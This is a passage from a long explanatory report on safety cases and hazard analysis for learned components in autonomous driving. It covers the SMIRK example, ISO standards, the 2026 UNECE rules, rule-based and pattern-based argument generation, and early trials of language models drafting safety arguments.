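# Automatic generation of safety arguments for machine-learning components in autonomous driving

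## Safety cases, hazard analysis and learned components in driving

Before a self-driving vehicle goes on public roads, its maker has to argue that it is acceptably safe. Engineers do this with a safety argument, in which broad claims rest on narrower ones and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case. Engineers have usually worked by hand, first looking for ways the vehicle could hurt someone and then writing the safety case. Researchers are now trying to automate parts of this work.

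Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require them. By their definition, a safety case supports a claim about a system "within a particular operating context". For a vehicle, that context is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the driving system is meant to work. Evidence from dry roads in daylight therefore does not support a claim about driving in rain at night.

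Engineers usually draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a GSN strategy, the reasoning step that breaks a goal into smaller goals. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Side boxes record the context in which a goal holds, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a reasoning step. The word "strategy" causes some confusion because engineers also use "safety strategy" to mean a design measure that controls a hazard, such as a backup sensor or a monitor.

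### One claim, from the top goal to a test result

Complete safety cases for learned components, the parts of a driving system trained on data, are rarely published. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The team kept the operational design domain as small as it could, limiting it to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

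One branch of SMIRK's argument runs as follows, with the labels from the published diagrams.

- G1.1, the top goal: the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies its safety requirements throughout the operational design domain. A side box records the assumption that the team defined those requirements correctly.
- G2.1: the trained model satisfies the requirements. A GSN strategy splits them into one about missed pedestrians and one about "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian.
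- G2.2: the component identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away.
- G2.5: the component meets its numerical performance targets. One target says that it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- G5.1 and G5.3: the model meets the requirements on verification data, a set of images that played no part in training. Engineers who had not built the model ran the tests.
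- G5.4: the test results demonstrate this. The solution beneath it is the verification report.

According to the report, the pedestrian detector missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%. With the anomaly detector switched on, the misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2%. The team accepted nearly eighteen times as many misses because the pedestrian detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, which was one per thousand images within 80 metres. It produced about two per thousand, and the anomaly detector cut that to 0.15. The miss rate at the bottom of the "missed pedestrian" branch therefore depends on a design choice made for the "ghost braking" branch, which is easy to overlook when reading the diagram one branch at a time.

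Software could also catch two problems in the arithmetic, neither of which changes the verdict. The 92,592 images include some with no pedestrian. Among the 87,012 that do show one, the miss rate with the anomaly detector is about 3.4%, still within the limit. One of the published tables also gives the misses within 50 metres as 2,972, but the number of pedestrians detected in the same images implies 2,927.

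The averages don't show a more serious problem with pedestrians who are partly outside the camera's view, entering or leaving the frame. Borg and colleagues report that the detector alone missed 165 of 1,031 in this group (16%), and that the miss rate was 22% with the anomaly detector. The requirement is still met because its 7% limit applies to the whole set of nearby images. All the pedestrians in the verification data are copies of three computer figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

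Even a true claim about the component does not guarantee a safe outcome for the car. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. The detector had met all its requirements. The safety case for a learned component therefore has to be part of a larger one for the vehicle.

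### Where the requirements come from

SMIRK's argument assumes that its safety requirements are the right ones. They came from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. If the analysts overlook a hazard, no goal in the argument will cover it, and the diagram won't show that anything is missing.

The car industry's standard method is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262. SMIRK's team held a HARA workshop and identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. They rated each hazard's severity and its controllability, meaning how well the people involved could still avert the harm. A full HARA also rates exposure, which is how often the dangerous situation occurs, and combines the three ratings into an integrity level.

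Suppose an analyst works through one event for a car with no driver: the car misses a pedestrian at night.

The malfunction is the driving system's failure to brake for a person in its path, and the driving situation is someone crossing an unlit country road as the car approaches at 70 km/h. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and a collision at that speed gets S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, and the rating is E3 if the analyst estimates that the car spends between 1% and 10% of its operating time in such conditions. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. The analyst picks C3, the worst rating, because nobody in the car can brake and a pedestrian in the dark has little chance of getting out of the way.

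A table in the standard maps S3, E3 and C3 to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of C, on a scale from A to D, where D is the strictest. Each step down in any one rating lowers the level by one, until only ordinary quality management remains. The analyst then writes a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall brake for any pedestrian in its path", and assigns it level C. The level determines how rigorous the development and testing have to be.

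The outcome depends on judgement. An analyst might choose E4 for a robotaxi that works mostly at night, which would raise the level to D, or C2 for a car with an attentive driver, which would lower it to B. SMIRK's team rated the controllability of a missed pedestrian as high because a driver can brake, but rated that of ghost braking as very low because a driver has no chance to counteract it. Two competent analysts could defend different levels for the same event, which complicates scoring a program's hazard analysis against a human one.

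System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses on how a system is controlled instead of how its parts malfunction. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what issues each command, what the command acts on, and what feedback comes back. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the brake command of a self-driving car, the unsafe cases include not braking for a pedestrian, braking for an obstacle that isn't there (ghost braking), braking too late, and releasing the brake while the pedestrian is still on the road. Finally, the analysts look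 for scenarios that could cause each unsafe command. For example, the detector might miss the pedestrian for half a second, and the planning software might then treat the road as clear. Much of STPA's appeal for software-heavy systems is that it can find scenarios like this one, in which no component has to break.

### Why learned components fit badly

Conventional safety engineering checks a component against its specification. A team writes down what the software must do, reviews the code against those requirements, and tests each one. Nobody can specify a pedestrian detector in enough detail for this, because that would mean defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning as replacing the detailed specification with representative data sets. Engineers must then judge whether the data represent conditions on the road, which is a vaguer question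 than whether code meets its specification.

The failures also depend on the data. SMIRK's simulator showed only the roadside objects that the developers added, so the model at first had hardly any examples of things that are not pedestrians. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders before it could tell people from simple shapes. A reviewer could not have found that weakness by reading the program code, because it came from the training data. On a real road the gaps are harder to list. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector, which might miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It might also read a sign correctly but assign it to the wrong lane, so that the car stops on a motorway because of a sign meant for the exit.

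A learned component can also cause harm without a fault in the ordinary engineering sense. A detector can overlook a person in dark clothes even when the processor works and the software runs as intended. The HARA example above called the missed pedestrian a malfunction, but that label is often doubtful for a learned detector.

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide up this ground.

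ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It also requires a safety case argument. MISRA, an industry body best known for its rules on writing safe C code, notes this requirement in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024).

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses harm from a system that works as designed but whose design or performance is not good enough for the situation, such as one that fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. The process sorts scenarios into known and unknown ones, and aims to reduce the share of both that leads to dangerous behaviour.

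ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adapts and extends the other two documents for learned components, with guidance on safety requirements, data, training, testing, monitoring in use, and the safety argument that connects them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

These documents leave a good deal open. As Borg and colleagues remark of SOTIF, such standards set high-level requirements, and each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it suffices. The University of York's method for learned components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), fills in much of the detail. SMIRK's team followed it. It has six stages:

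1. Safety assurance scoping: state what the component does in the system, and which of the system's safety requirements fall on it.
2. Safety requirements assurance: translate those into requirements that a model can meet and a test can check, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Data management assurance: specify what the data must contain, and show that the training and test sets comply.
4. Model learning assurance: justify the type of model and the way the team trained it, and test it internally.
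5. Model verification assurance: test the model on data that has not influenced the training in any way.
6. Model deployment assurance: put the model into the system, and show that the system's safety requirements hold there and will go on holding in operation.

The stages form a loop, so after a bad result in stage 5 the team may return to stage 2 for a new requirement and to stage 3 for more data. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a reusable GSN argument with placeholders that the team fills with facts about its own system. These placeholders make the patterns obvious candidates for automation.

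### What there is to automate

"Automatic generation of safety arguments" can refer to three different jobs, and publications do not always make clear which one they mean.

Hazard analysis comes first in the process. In SMIRK, this was a workshop that identified the missed pedestrian and ghost braking as hazards. A program that automates this step takes a description of a system and returns hazards, ratings, unsafe control actions or safety goals.

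Then someone has to choose safety strategies. SMIRK's designers decided to control ghost braking with an anomaly detector, and to use it only for objects at least ten metres away because it proved unreliable at close range. A program that automated this step would take a hazard and propose a measure against it. This is design work, and its mistakes end up in the vehicle. The choice can be hard, as SMIRK's anomaly detector solved one problem but made another worse.

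The remaining job is to write the argument, which means arranging the claims, choosing the GSN strategies and linking each lowest claim to its evidence. It is the most clerical of the three jobs, but someone still has to judge whether a test result supports the claim above it.

An error in an early step carries through to the final safety argument. If the hazard analysis leaves out pedestrians at night, even a flawless argument generator will produce an argument that doesn't cover them. Good results on one step are therefore weak evidence about the others, and a generated argument that reads well may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody checked.

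### The UN rules of June 2026 and the growing workload

Even a small system needs a large safety case. SMIRK came out of a two-year project and has one learned component, which only had to handle a single pedestrian in good light. AMLAS required 34 separate documents, data sets and other items to support the argument for that component. A self-driving car has a far wider operational design domain and many learned components, and AMLAS requires a safety case for each one.

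Regulators are now making such work compulsory. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach and a safety management system, meaning the processes a company uses to manage safety across its organisation.

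The rules consist of two instruments, and the June vote made neither binding everywhere. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. The other instrument is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement, to which the United States belongs. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each signatory is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, in whole or in part, but may give notice that it cannot.

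The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that both draft instruments depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which appeared seven weeks before the vote, reports that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to support this with a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which the relevant authority can review.

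Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes some of the detailed provisions of Regulation No. 185. In the safety case, the manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors judge whether the combined coverage of simulation, test-track and real-road results supports the claims. The evidence must also cover conditions at and beyond the edges of the domain. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has reason to emphasize coverage, and its article is a poor guide to how much weight assessors will give to everything else. The quoted passages do not prescribe a notation for the argument or a method of hazard analysis.

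Manufacturers and authorities will need to settle many such details. A guidance document on applying both instruments, which covers the structure of the safety case among other topics, went to the forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers have more of the safety argument to write with each learned component and each extension of the domain to new roads or weather. The argument also grows after approval, because the rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, and an incident on the road can undermine a claim that the authority has already accepted.

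## Generating arguments from design models and patterns

One way to automate a safety argument is for an engineer to write the reasoning once, as an argument pattern with placeholders, and for a program to fill in the placeholders from the project's existing design models, hazard tables and test reports. The program follows fixed rules, so an engineer can predict its output.

### The case for fixed rules

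A reader should be able to trace any claim in a safety argument to the test or vehicle part it concerns. Handwritten arguments often make this difficult. In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues repeat a nickname for the worst of them, "cartoon arguments", which follow a familiar outline but contain little about the specific system. If a program copies each component name, figure and document reference from the project's files, an assessor can check them against those files. Copying would also prevent errors like the wrong miss count in one of SMIRK's tables.

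Two engineers can write different arguments from the same pattern and design, because patterns contain optional branches and alternative lines of reasoning that engineers usually choose among by experience. Written rules make these choices consistent. This saves work in review because, once an assessor has accepted the pattern and the rules, any difference between two versions of the argument must come from the system or its evidence. A language model can also fill in a pattern's placeholders, but its wording may change from one run to the next. NASA (2015) set out a theory of argument patterns that includes a generic algorithm for filling them in once engineers have specified the data.

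Empty placeholders are useful too. When an analysis is missing, the program built by Hawkins and colleagues leaves the element blank, so the gap is visible in the diagram. A person writing to a deadline could instead hide the gap with a vague sentence.

Generating an argument from models and patterns does not make its claims true. Hawkins and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguishes doubt about an argument's logic from doubt about how well people understand the system and its surroundings. Rushby thinks formal methods and automation can eliminate doubt about the logic, but that understanding the system still takes expert judgement.

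### Weaving a pattern into a design model

A placeholder in an argument pattern is called a role. One pattern that Hawkins and colleagues use contains the goal "{trusted software component X} enforces its local policy", where the words in braces are the role. To fill it, a program needs the location of the project's list of trusted components.

A weaving model stores that information by linking each role to a kind of element in the project's design files. For example, it might link "component" to the component entries of a specification in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems. Because the links point to kinds of element rather than individual parts, the same weaving model works for any system described in AADL.

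Most patterns need information from several files. An argument about how a component fails might take the component from the AADL specification, its possible errors from a separate error model, and the effects of those errors from a failure modes and effects analysis, which is a table of the ways each part can fail and the consequences. The weaving model also records how these files depend on one another. For example, each failure in the table must correspond to an error type in the error model.

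The program then works in four steps:

1. It finds the elements of the pattern that contain roles.
2. It looks up each role in the weaving model to see what kind of information the role needs.
3. It fetches that information from the design files.
4. It writes out the completed argument in a form that a GSN editor can open.

When a goal has to appear once per component, the program counts the matching components and copies the goal and everything beneath it that many times.

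Hawkins and colleagues tried this on a controller that takes clear-text messages from one network, encrypts their content and sends them out on another, while the routing headers travel unencrypted through a bypass. The overall policy is that no unencrypted content may reach the outgoing network. The encryption unit and the bypass must both be trustworthy for this, so the pattern needs a goal for each, plus one about how the parts work together. The program generated the complete high-level argument from the AADL specification and the pattern. The example concerns security, is very small and has no learned component. Hawkins and colleagues claim only to have shown feasibility, and leave larger systems and industrial patterns to later work.

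Engineers can make mistakes in the weaving model itself. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly write in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation* that engineers must capture the dependencies between models "explicitly, completely and correctly". If an engineer links a role to the wrong kind of element, every argument generated with that mapping will contain the same error.

Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2021) also start from design models in *Automated Method for Assurance Case Construction from System Design Models*. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) comes closer to a commercial vehicle. The researchers formalised a set of patterns for an industrial automated valet parking system and used a tool-integration framework to fill them in. They concede that people may always have to write the patterns.

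### Contracts between components

Weaving starts from the design of a whole system. A supplier who sells one component to several vehicle makers doesn't have that design, and each maker has different safety requirements. *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, has the supplier describe the component with contracts instead.

A contract is a pair ⟨A, G⟩, where the component delivers the guarantees G if the assumptions A hold in its surroundings. Strong contracts contain assumptions that every vehicle using the component must satisfy, such as the permitted range of an input. Weak contracts, written ⟨B, H⟩, add guarantees H that apply only in vehicles where the extra assumptions B also hold.

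The generation rules build the argument from the top down. The top goal states that the component meets the safety requirements the vehicle maker has given it. The goals beneath it cover the strong contracts, the requirements and the consistency of the contracts with one another. Each requirement has its own goal, supported by the weak contracts that address it. The rules then put each contract's assumptions in a context box and search for a neighbouring component whose guarantee satisfies them. The procedure repeats for that component's assumptions. Where evidence is missing, the rules mark the goal as undeveloped.

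The example is a fuel-level estimator from Scania's trucks and buses. If the gauge shows more fuel than the tank holds, the engine could stop suddenly on a motorway. The requirement therefore limits the estimator's deviation from the true level to 5%. The estimator's weak contract guarantees a deviation of at most 1%, assuming (among other things) that the fuel-consumption signal is accurate to within 1%. The engine management system supplies that signal, and its contract guarantees accuracy to within 0.4% as long as its status data are less than 0.3 seconds old. The 0.4% guarantee satisfies the estimator's 1% assumption, and the estimator's 1% guarantee satisfies the 5% requirement.

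The rules don't check the last of these comparisons. The claim that the contract is right for the requirement is a separate goal that needs its own evidence, and Sljivo and colleagues give it as an example of a claim that may stay undeveloped. They print only part of the resulting argument and acknowledge that it leaves out matters such as failure modes. They had not yet built the rules into a tool.

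Contracts suit the estimator because its assumptions concern signals from other components, whereas a pedestrian detector's assumptions concern the road. Its contract might guarantee a low miss rate if there is enough daylight and the whole person is in the frame, but no other component can guarantee how people will stand in front of a car. Those assumptions have to come from the operational design domain, and someone has to argue that the domain ensures them.

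### Searching for evidence: the remote-control car

Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, use a program to work out the intermediate goals of the assurance case. They tested this on DeepNNCar, a small remote-control car that drives on an indoor track and carries a camera, a lidar (laser distance sensor) and a Raspberry Pi computer. The top claim was that the car's automatic emergency braking keeps it a safe distance behind another car.

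Before the program runs, people translate the certification criterion into a precise top claim and fill an evidence store. For DeepNNCar, the store is a table of 14 rows, each giving a claim about a component, the kind of evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. In the lidar row, for example, the claim is that the lidar gives distance readings up to 12 metres, and the assumption is that the scanning motor works. The developer decides when evidence is good enough to support a claim.

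The program then repeats three operations:

- Seal: search the store for evidence that directly supports a goal and, if there is enough, close the branch.
- Expand: if there is none, replace the goal with goals for the components it depends on, as shown in the architecture model.
- Link: reuse a branch that the program has already completed elsewhere.

If a goal has no sufficient evidence and the program can't break it down further, the search stops and the top claim remains unproven.

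For DeepNNCar, the program first split emergency braking into three branches: measuring the distance to the obstacle, detecting the obstacle and applying the brakes. The distance branch led to the lidar, and the detection branch led to the camera. The braking branch led to several other functions, including wheel slip and speed, and through them to the wheel-speed sensor. By the sixth iteration, every branch ended in evidence.

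Finally, experts score the evidence. For example, they gave the lidar's precision 0.8 for distances up to three metres and 0.5 for six to twelve metres. They weight and combine the scores for each piece of evidence, and the results are used to score the goals above it in the diagram. A goal that needs all its subgoals (AND) gets the lowest of their scores, while a goal that needs only one (OR) gets the highest.

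The example that illustrates this scheme contains two errors. The car must be safe both when the leading car has stopped and when it is moving. Ramakrishna and colleagues write that the claim needs evidence for both cases, but they join the two branches with OR. The top claim therefore gets the score of the better-supported branch, however weak the evidence for the other. The second error is in the top claim, where the printed formula requires the minimum safe distance to be at least as large as the measured distance, the opposite of what the text explains. Both errors are in parts that people wrote, and a program that follows fixed rules will reproduce them without detecting them.

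Ramakrishna and colleagues expected the method to save time and money, but they report no timings and do not compare the quality of the generated argument with that of the fragment they drew by hand. They also say the tool is not yet fully functional.

### Choosing the patterns

All these methods leave the choice of patterns to people. *Automating Pattern Selection for Assurance Case Development for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCELERATE, a tool that automates this choice by treating it as a coverage problem.

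Each pattern in the library can use some of the artifacts a project has produced, such as hazard lists, architecture models and test reports. The task is to find the smallest collection of patterns that together can use every artifact. Suppose a project has a hazard list, a component model, a test report and a report on the training data. Pattern P1 uses the hazard list and the component model, P2 uses both reports, and P3 uses only the test report. The smallest collection is P1 and P2.

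ACCELERATE selects patterns by comparing graphs of their concepts with graphs of the concepts in the project's documents. A separate program fills in the selected patterns, and ACCELERATE then scores the finished argument with two coverage metrics. The project page by scope-lab-vu (2022), the research group's GitHub account, reports a trial on a self-driving vehicle in the CARLA driving simulator and describes the savings in time and effort as significant. The page says the tool will be released "in the coming months" but doesn't list a release.

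A small collection isn't necessarily convincing. In the example above, P3 might contain the argument that the testers were independent of the developers, and the selection would drop it because P2 already uses the test report. Coverage also concerns only existing documents, so an argument can have full coverage and still leave out a hazard that nobody analysed.

### Choosing safety strategies by rule

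The methods described so far arrange claims about a design that engineers have already settled. In *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers*, Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam (2020) automate part of the design, the choice of safety strategies. They call these strategies "safety patterns", a term that refers to parts of the vehicle, such as monitors and backup sensors, rather than argument patterns.

Their language, SafPat, describes a system as a list of facts about its functions, which of them are software and which are hardware, and the channels between them. Each hazard belongs to a function and has a severity and a type. "Loss" means the function has stopped working, "erroneous" means it gives wrong output, and "omission" means it fails to produce an output when one is due. Other types cover output that comes too early or too late. The list also includes facts about which hazards can cause which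 others.

A set of rules then determines when a strategy controls a hazard.

| Safety strategy | What it adds | Hazard it controls, and the main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A part that expects regular signs of life from a function and sends a fail-safe signal when they stop | Loss of the function |
| Runtime monitor | A part that compares a function's inputs with its outputs and sends a fail-safe signal if they don't fit | Wrong output, if the monitor receives every input and output |
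| Two-version programming | A second version of the function, with voters that compare the results | Wrong output of software, if the second version receives every input |
| Triple modular redundancy | Two further copies of a part, with a voter | Wrong output of a part that isn't software |
| Heterogeneous duplex redundancy | A second part or a second route for a message, with a voter | Hardware faults, or messages that a part on the route fails to pass on |

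A hazard counts as uncontrolled unless a rule shows that it is controlled, and a hazard with several causes stays uncontrolled until a strategy covers every cause. To find designs, a logic solver tries the strategies wherever the rules allow them, up to a number the engineer sets. It can then recommend the designs that control the most hazards.

Dantas and colleagues applied this to two simplified automotive systems. For an adaptive cruise control, the solver found five designs that control all the identified hazards. The one they print has triple redundancy for the distance and speed sensors, a monitor on the control software and a watchdog on the whole function. For a battery management system, where the danger is an overcharged battery exploding, the solver found four such designs. A firewall in that system can wrongly block the signal to stop charging, so the printed designs send the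 signal by a second route. Both studies used only block diagrams, and nobody built the designs or measured whether they would prevent accidents.

### A camera detector and a braking planner

The method is easiest to follow on a small case, invented here for illustration. A camera sends images to a learned pedestrian detector, the detector reports to a planner, and the planner commands the brakes. In SafPat, an engineer could write:

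```
cp(aeb). cp(cam). cp(det). cp(pln). cp(brk).
subcp(det,aeb). subcp(pln,aeb). sw(det). sw(pln).
ch(c1,cam,det). ch(c2,det,pln). ch(c3,pln,brk).
hz(h0,aeb,err,cat).
hz(h1,det,err,cat). hz(h2,det,loss,cat). hz(h3,pln,err,cat).
subHz(h1,h0). subHz(h2,h0). subHz(h3,h0).
```

The first three lines list the functions, state that the detector and planner are software inside the emergency-braking function, and give the channels. The remaining lines describe the hazards, all rated catastrophic. The car fails to brake correctly (h0) if the detector gives wrong output (h1), the detector stops working (h2), or the planner gives wrong output (h3).

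With no strategies in place, no rule supports control of h1, h2 or h3, so they count as uncontrolled, and so does h0. Suppose the engineer lets the solver place one watchdog, two monitors and two second versions. A watchdog on the detector controls h2. For h1, the solver can use a monitor or a second version of the detector, and for h3 it has the same two options with the planner. This gives four designs without superfluous parts, and h0 counts as controlled in each.

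If the engineer picks the design with two monitors, a weaving program could turn it into an argument. The top goal would be that the braking function controls the hazard of failing to brake. A GSN strategy would split this into a goal for each cause. The goal for cause h1 would be "the monitor on channels c1 and c2 controls wrong output from the detector", supported by the monitor's test report. Every element would trace back to a line of the model, and running the program again would produce the same diagram.

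The model leaves out how components behave, and whether the car is any safer depends on that behavior. The rule classifies h1 as controlled because the monitor receives the detector's input and output. But when the detector misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road, the monitor can flag the error only if it has its own way of detecting the pedestrian. Adding a second version of the detector has a similar weakness, because two networks trained on the same images may well miss the same person, and the voter will then receive matching outputs. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only how components connect, and they leave behavior to future work.

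SMIRK's anomaly detector, which works much like a runtime monitor, reduced ghost braking but caused the system to miss more pedestrians. The rules in the table would treat both kinds of mistake as "erroneous", and none of them adds a new hazard when a strategy has side effects. An engineer could write a more detailed model, with separate hazards for missed pedestrians and ghost braking and a rule for how the anomaly detector affects each, but only after tests had revealed the trade-off.

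### The learned component as a box

In every method above, the program can only arrange what the models contain, and design models usually contain very little about a learned component. In the example, the detector is one software function with two channels. An engineer could model the inner functions of a conventional braking controller, and the program could build an argument about each, but a neural network's layers and weights have no requirements of their own.

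DeepNNCar's evidence store shows the typical level of detail. It has one row for the obstacle detector, a neural network called MobileNet V2. The row lists the claim that the detector recognises a car between 0.1 and 1 metre away, software testing as the evidence, and the assumptions that the network receives a camera frame and that the "model weights are correct". But the correctness of the weights is most of what an argument about a learned component has to establish. The row for the car's learned steering includes the assumption that the model has seen the track before, which would exclude nearly everything of interest on a public road.

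The generated argument is weaker still. In the run that Ramakrishna and colleagues describe, the program finds no evidence for the obstacle detector, so it expands the goal using the architecture model. The model shows only that the detector depends on the camera, so the program creates a goal for the camera, finds the camera's test results and closes the branch. The claim that the network detects the car ahead then rests on evidence that the camera takes usable pictures. An engineer could repair this by attaching the detector's own tests, but that part of the argument would then contain only a requirement and a test result.

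Such a box can leave out a lot. For example, a program would correctly mark SMIRK's miss-rate goal as met, but the box would not show that the detector missed pedestrians at the edge of the frame far more often than those elsewhere.

### Patterns written for learned components

Defenders of fixed rules can attribute this to the patterns, which were written for conventional systems. Better patterns would include placeholders for the missing claims, which the program would have to fill or show as gaps.

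Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AMLAS, provide such patterns in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Their main pattern resembles the box, with verification results supporting a claim that the model meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. But it also requires a separate argument for trusting each thing the claim depends on, including the requirements, the training data, the test data and the model.

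For data, the argument covers relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. If pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused failures before, for example, balance requires enough examples of them in the training set, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented. For the model, the argument covers performance, robustness and interpretability, and the pattern also calls for a claim that the performance metrics suit the requirement. Picardi and colleagues want a separate team to assemble the verification data, look for rare and difficult cases, and withhold the data from the developers until the model is final.

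With this pattern, a single test result would no longer be enough for the detector in the example to pass. A missing analysis of the training data would show up as a gap in the diagram. Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues designed the patterns in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* to work with existing tools that generate evidence about neural networks, so programs could fill some of these gaps. Pattern libraries are also expanding to cover newer technology. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions.

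So the reply answers the charge that generated arguments must leave out the data and the training, but it is less convincing on whether fixed rules can complete the new claims. A program can count the pedestrians with bicycles in a data set, but someone has to think of looking for them and decide how many are enough. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover what a modern AI system can do after training it, rather than defining this beforehand. They mainly discuss generative models, but developers discover a driving model's weaknesses in the same way, and a pattern can't include a placeholder for a weakness that nobody has found yet.

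Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) doubt that filling in placeholders is the right aim. They wrote templates for autonomous systems with learned components, covering the requirements, the hazard analysis, a runtime monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. At one extreme, they write, a template resembles a legal form for a will, where all the thinking is done and only the details are missing. They intend theirs to support the engineer's reasoning. Each template includes examples of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, such as an untreated hazard or tests that covered too little. Engineers have to answer these, and the argument's structure changes as they do, which is hard to reconcile with a program that returns the same structure for every system.

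SMIRK's team used the AMLAS patterns for data, training and verification, and still concluded in its safety argument that the detector meets its requirements. A program could have filled in the same patterns correctly and produced the same conclusion. Changing that conclusion would have required an engineer to examine the misses at the edge of the frame and decide that people entering the frame needed a separate limit.

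## Drafting arguments with language models

A program that follows fixed rules can use only what someone has put into a formal model. Much of what a development team knows is in ordinary documents, such as design descriptions, test reports and audit records. A large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, can read these documents and write a safety argument from them.

### The proponents' case

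Supporters of using language models to draft assurance cases point first to the workload. Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* that the assurance case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. Engineers can take several months to write and revise a first draft, whereas a language model produces a short one within minutes.

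Odu and colleagues also want to make it possible to draft arguments without formal design models. The weaving program described earlier needs a specification in a language such as AADL, which not every team has. An engineer can instead give a language model a plain description of the system, whatever method the team used to design it.

Finding the evidence takes time too. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) describe how, in a small company with no compliance staff, the relevant facts are scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records, and it is often unclear which of them count as evidence for which requirement. A language model with a search tool can go through the files and attach what it finds to the claims.

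Odu and colleagues recommend that the model write a draft and that experts correct it. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents an online tool of the same name that divides the work this way. The user picks one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, and supplies an argument pattern and facts about the system. The tool returns a draft, converts it into a GSN diagram and lets the user edit it. The paper evaluates a different feature, which checks whether an existing argument follows a given pattern. The evidence on the drafts comes from separate experiments.

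### GPT-4 and the 32 safety cases

Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial without patterns, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*. They first put 19 questions about GSN to GPT-4. Two graduate students rated the answers from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate), and the average was 1.44. But GPT-4 got some of the shapes wrong, putting assumptions and justifications in brackets instead of ovals.

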